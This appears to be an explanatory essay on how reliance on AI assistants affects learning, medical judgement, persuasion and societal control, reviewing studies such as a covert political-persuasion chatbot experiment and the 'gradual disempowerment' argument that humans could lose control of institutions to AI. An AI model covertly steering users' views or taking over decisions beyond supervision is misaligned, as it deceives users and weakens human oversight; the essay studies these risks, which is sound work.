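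PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants in the experiments were paid the same however good their advice was, so people with more at stake might have questioned the language model harder. The early experiments also asked participants to advise an imaginary friend, though the result held later for topics that mattered to the participants. Shallow knowledge is also sometimes enough. Someone who wants to know when to plant tomatoes this year may reasonably prefer a quick answer to learning about gardening in depth.

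In a much smaller but better-known experiment at the MIT Media Lab, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity using electrodes on the scalp. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote without help, and Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

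In their comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation. One reason for caution is that weak connectivity during a task does not show that a person has lost any ability. Testing for that requires taking the assistant away. Kosmyna and colleagues did this in their last session, but only 18 people took part, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. A comparison between two groups of nine can reliably detect only very large differences.

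*PAUSE* also describes a far larger body of evidence, 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and they later remembered less of that material in supervised tests, which measured what they could do unaided. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes in their lives could have contributed.

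Other research on education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, although gains in students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile. These findings are compatible with Melumad and Yun's, since a student may learn more by asking an assistant to explain a mistake than by using only a textbook, but may learn almost nothing by asking it to write the essay. Assistants also do not seem to stop people from exploring for themselves. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited a wider range of websites after they adopted language models.

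### Advice about symptoms

Medical advice is a harder test because a wrong answer can injure someone. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots usually identified a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. Participants who used the same chatbots identified one much less often, and did no better than the group without them.

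Part of the difficulty was communication. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. A better model could prompt the patient for the missing symptom, so this result may not last. But it shows that people can come to rely on an assistant whose knowledge they can't yet use well.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes how search engines can mislead patients by giving prominence to severe or unlikely diseases, and can make anxious people more anxious. But search results are visibly fragmented and inconsistent, which helps explain why patients have continued to treat doctors as the main authority. An assistant combines such results into one coherent explanation that fits the details the patient has given, which removes a useful warning that the evidence is mixed.

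It is unclear whether patients trust that explanation too much. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. These experiments mostly recorded intentions, which may differ from what people do when they have alarming symptoms. The question became more pressing in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* stresses that underestimating urgency is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. Overestimating mainly wastes appointments, while underestimating can delay life-saving treatment.

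### The Google effect

Psychologists raised similar worries about search engines. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported four experiments in *Science*. When people expected to have access to information later, they remembered it less well but remembered better where to find it. The experiments also suggested that hard questions made people think of computers. After trying to answer such questions, people were slower to name the colour of printed words related to the internet, presumably because the words' meaning distracted them. This became known as the "Google Stroop effect", after a classic colour-naming test.

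The Stroop result has not held up well. A large project that repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce it in 2018, and a 2020 replication found no conclusive evidence for it (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*). The broader idea that people rely on the internet instead of their memory has more support. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled earlier research and found the effect more likely on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew a lot.

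So search engines probably did change what people remember, without making them unable to think. This is mildly reassuring about assistants, but people who rely on assistants may also stop practising judgement. When the assistant is unavailable, someone who never learned to weigh two conflicting trials can't look up that skill as they would a forgotten drug dose. Gong and Yang's finding about prior knowledge also suggests that today's experienced doctors are a poor guide to how assistants will affect doctors who may have used them since medical school.

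### An assistant can argue back

A search engine can favour one side of a dispute by ranking that side's pages higher. An assistant can also respond to a reader's objections, which a search engine can't do, and it is now better at this than most people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

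| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people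 to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. There was no sign that the AI made arguments people could not have made themselves, but readers who want to check its longer replies still have to do so at human speed.

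Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more worrying case, in which a company secretly instructs its assistant to influence users. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Other participants used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which shifted support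 by 21 points.

The covert version had few chances to persuade. Four in ten participants never saw it mention basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did, the relevant sentences totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. But low exposure is only part of the explanation, because participants with more openings received more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded.

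Timing might also exaggerate the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was probably strongest. In a separate test about social media, the effect of a guided conversation fell by about 40 percent in three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert campaign's.

Covert influence also had a drawback for the company, because participants rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could hide its influence better by giving the instruction only to some users or only before an election. It could also train the model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not try. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election. If half the voters used the assistant and it moved 1 percent of those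 users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 1 point.

Both experiments suggest that an assistant influences users most when they ask for its opinion. At present they seldom do so about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who depended on an assistant for most decisions would presumably ask more often. If they also accepted its answers automatically, as the extended mind thesis requires for a tool to hold part of someone's beliefs, the assistant would not need to hide anything to influence them.

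### When a whole group stops practising

A person who loses a skill can usually ask someone who still has it for help, but this becomes harder when everyone hands the same work to assistants. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* also uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of a shared understanding of its own software, and credits this use to Storey. Nobody on such a team may be able to explain how the whole system works, even if each programmer can explain the part written last week.

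*Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this concern mathematically. Each person has a stock of unaided ability and a stock of debt, meaning work produced with AI that the person could not reproduce, check or correct. In each period, people choose what fraction of the difficult steps to hand over to AI and how much to practise without help. Using AI purely as a tutor counts as handing over nothing, so the same assistant can add to a person's debt or help reduce it, depending on how it is used.

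A simple calculation shows why a group may not notice the loss until late. Suppose a hospital department has ten doctors, each with the same independent chance of being able to choose the right blood thinner for a difficult patient without an assistant.

| Chance that one doctor can do it unaided | Chance that at least one of the ten can |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% |

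If the share of capable doctors falls from half to a fifth, the department can still nearly always find one. If it falls to a twentieth, the department has none more often than not. In reality, each doctor's chance of being capable is not independent of the others', since doctors who trained together with the same assistant probably have the same gaps. A hospital could guard against this by having a few doctors practise regularly without the assistant, but it would have to pay for work that looks unnecessary while the assistant is running.

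### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry about dependence to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their economy, culture and governments without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, and without any AI system plotting to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
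2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
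6. People could therefore lose influence over all of them together, perhaps for good.

The second step, which is the most original, concerns the economy. Companies pay people for labour they need, and people spend their wages on things they want. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because growers, shippers and baristas wanted to earn a living, and because the buyer earned one too. If AI did these people's work, nobody would have to pay them, and fewer companies would find it worthwhile to produce what they want.

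Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to those of some oil states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and have less reason to give them a say. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit on his power. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to spread less easily because it needed living people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such an ideology could survive if AI systems spread it.

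Competition drives the third step, just as it pushes companies to stop approving each of an agent's actions. A country whose army and civil service wait for people to check every decision may fall behind its rivals. People also stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. If students avoid a profession and employers stop training beginners, there will be fewer people to take the work back, even if everyone later regrets giving it up.

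### Why gradual change might not be safe

All this could happen at the pace assumed in the gradual-augmentation argument. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that bottlenecks will slow the spread of AI and that no year will look like a sharp break. But they reject the inference that slow change is safe because people can adapt to it. People adapted to earlier machines partly by striking, voting and moving to jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI gradually weakens those means of adapting, extra time helps less.

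The early signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, because cheaper machines make people's work more valuable while many essential tasks still require people. Wages then collapse before the process is complete, because too many workers compete for the few such tasks that are left. Workers would therefore be most prosperous, and perhaps least inclined to object, shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power.

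People could lose influence without becoming poor. If AI multiplied the world's output by ten and governments shared out a tenth of it, people would receive as much as the entire world economy produces today, but they would have a say over only a tenth of the new economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and consider it an enormous loss even for people who live comfortably. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems and their owners outbid everyone else for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

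Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI to pay everyone an income, this would move the problem without solving it. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for money, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. This risk is a good reason to protect voting rights and independent courts before such payments begin, but it does little to justify refusing the payments, because people with neither wages nor payments would have even less power.

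### Owners, voters and strikers

The most detailed criticism is that a few people would gain power, rather than everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will still own companies, land and shares when their labour is worthless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Human owners would also be the main customers for culture, so a film or an ideology that harmed its audience would lose ground to one that helped people flourish. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, then agree among themselves to prevent it. The paper's guess is that humans are about ten times less likely to all lose power while AI systems do what their developers intend than to face an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe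 caused by AI systems that do not.

The critic also denies that handing decisions to AI is always a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a trustworthy AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. But a society that handed over nearly every decision would still need a way to change its mind, as patients can by choosing another surgeon.

A defender of the original argument answers in *Also very rough response* that people could lose control even if AI systems satisfied their developers reasonably well, because satisfying a developer is a much lower standard than serving humanity as a whole. The defender also doubts that everyone could stay powerful by owning a small share of the whole economy, partly because such a share would be hard to put together. Both sides rely on guesses about how hard companies and countries will compete. The dispute makes little practical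 difference to someone who owns nothing, because a society run by a few dozen owners would need that person's work and consent no more than one run by machines would.

People may also resist AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that theories of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive, including feedback that makes each problem worse but little that would correct it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and well placed to organise. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union's employment protections and stricter AI laws might reduce the harm, while China's government can more directly control how companies use AI.

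Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and so cause it. Even slow technical progress could therefore lead to sudden political conflict before AI can replace most workers.

This is the strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues because it identifies who would stop the process and how, but it depends on timing. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios had no other way to get good scripts. The machine-breakers had less success, and the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived. Strikes are powerful only while employers need the strikers, and even votes are secure only if the people who count them and enforce the result respect them. The critic's suggestion that society can deal with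 the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge has the same weakness. It is good advice if they become obvious while people still have bargaining power, but the model in which wages rise before they collapse shows how they could become obvious too late.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to start measuring human influence. They suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much of the culture people consume comes from AI. Researchers could use these figures to detect a loss of human control that wouldn't show up in wages or economic growth.

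### People as parts of a larger system

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries about a different kind of dependence, in which people become components of an AI system too large for anyone to understand. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) argues that AI systems already exceed people in some respects, despite serious deficits in others, and that one or more of these systems will connect search engines, apps, sensors and data centres across the world into what she calls a global brain. In her account, people who exchange information with the global brain become part of it. They become "d-nodes", or dynamical nodes, which both send it data and change in response to what it returns.

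Schneider thinks such a system may already exist in an early form, but admits that this is hard to establish. Its owners need not have planned its behaviour. Each company tests its own products, but thousands of competing AI systems interacting online could together behave in ways none of them would alone, much as studying a single bird does not explain how a flock moves. In an interview with Nautilus, she describes a small example in which ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that a user write to her, and the user eventually came to her office.

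The idea of a d-node barely distinguishes assistants from search engines. People already exchange information with a search engine in both directions, since their clicks affect its rankings and they read the top results. Shoppers do the same with a market, since their purchases affect prices and they respond to those prices. With assistants, more information passes each way, because people tell them about their health, work and relationships and receive advice tailored to their situation.

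Schneider also reverses the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers ask whether a tool has become part of a person, while she asks whether a person has become part of the tool. Either can happen without the other. Schneider doubts that using a laptop extends anyone's mind, though she thinks a closely integrated brain implant could. Otto knew what was in his notebook and where it ended, but a d-node may not know which companies' systems it belongs to, who controls them or how many there are.

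That ignorance would make it harder to go back. In Schneider's example, an employee who objects to Google Docs still has to use it to work because the office edits its documents there. That employee could at least name the service and campaign for another, but might not know what to stop using if the office's assistant passed each request to several other companies' systems.
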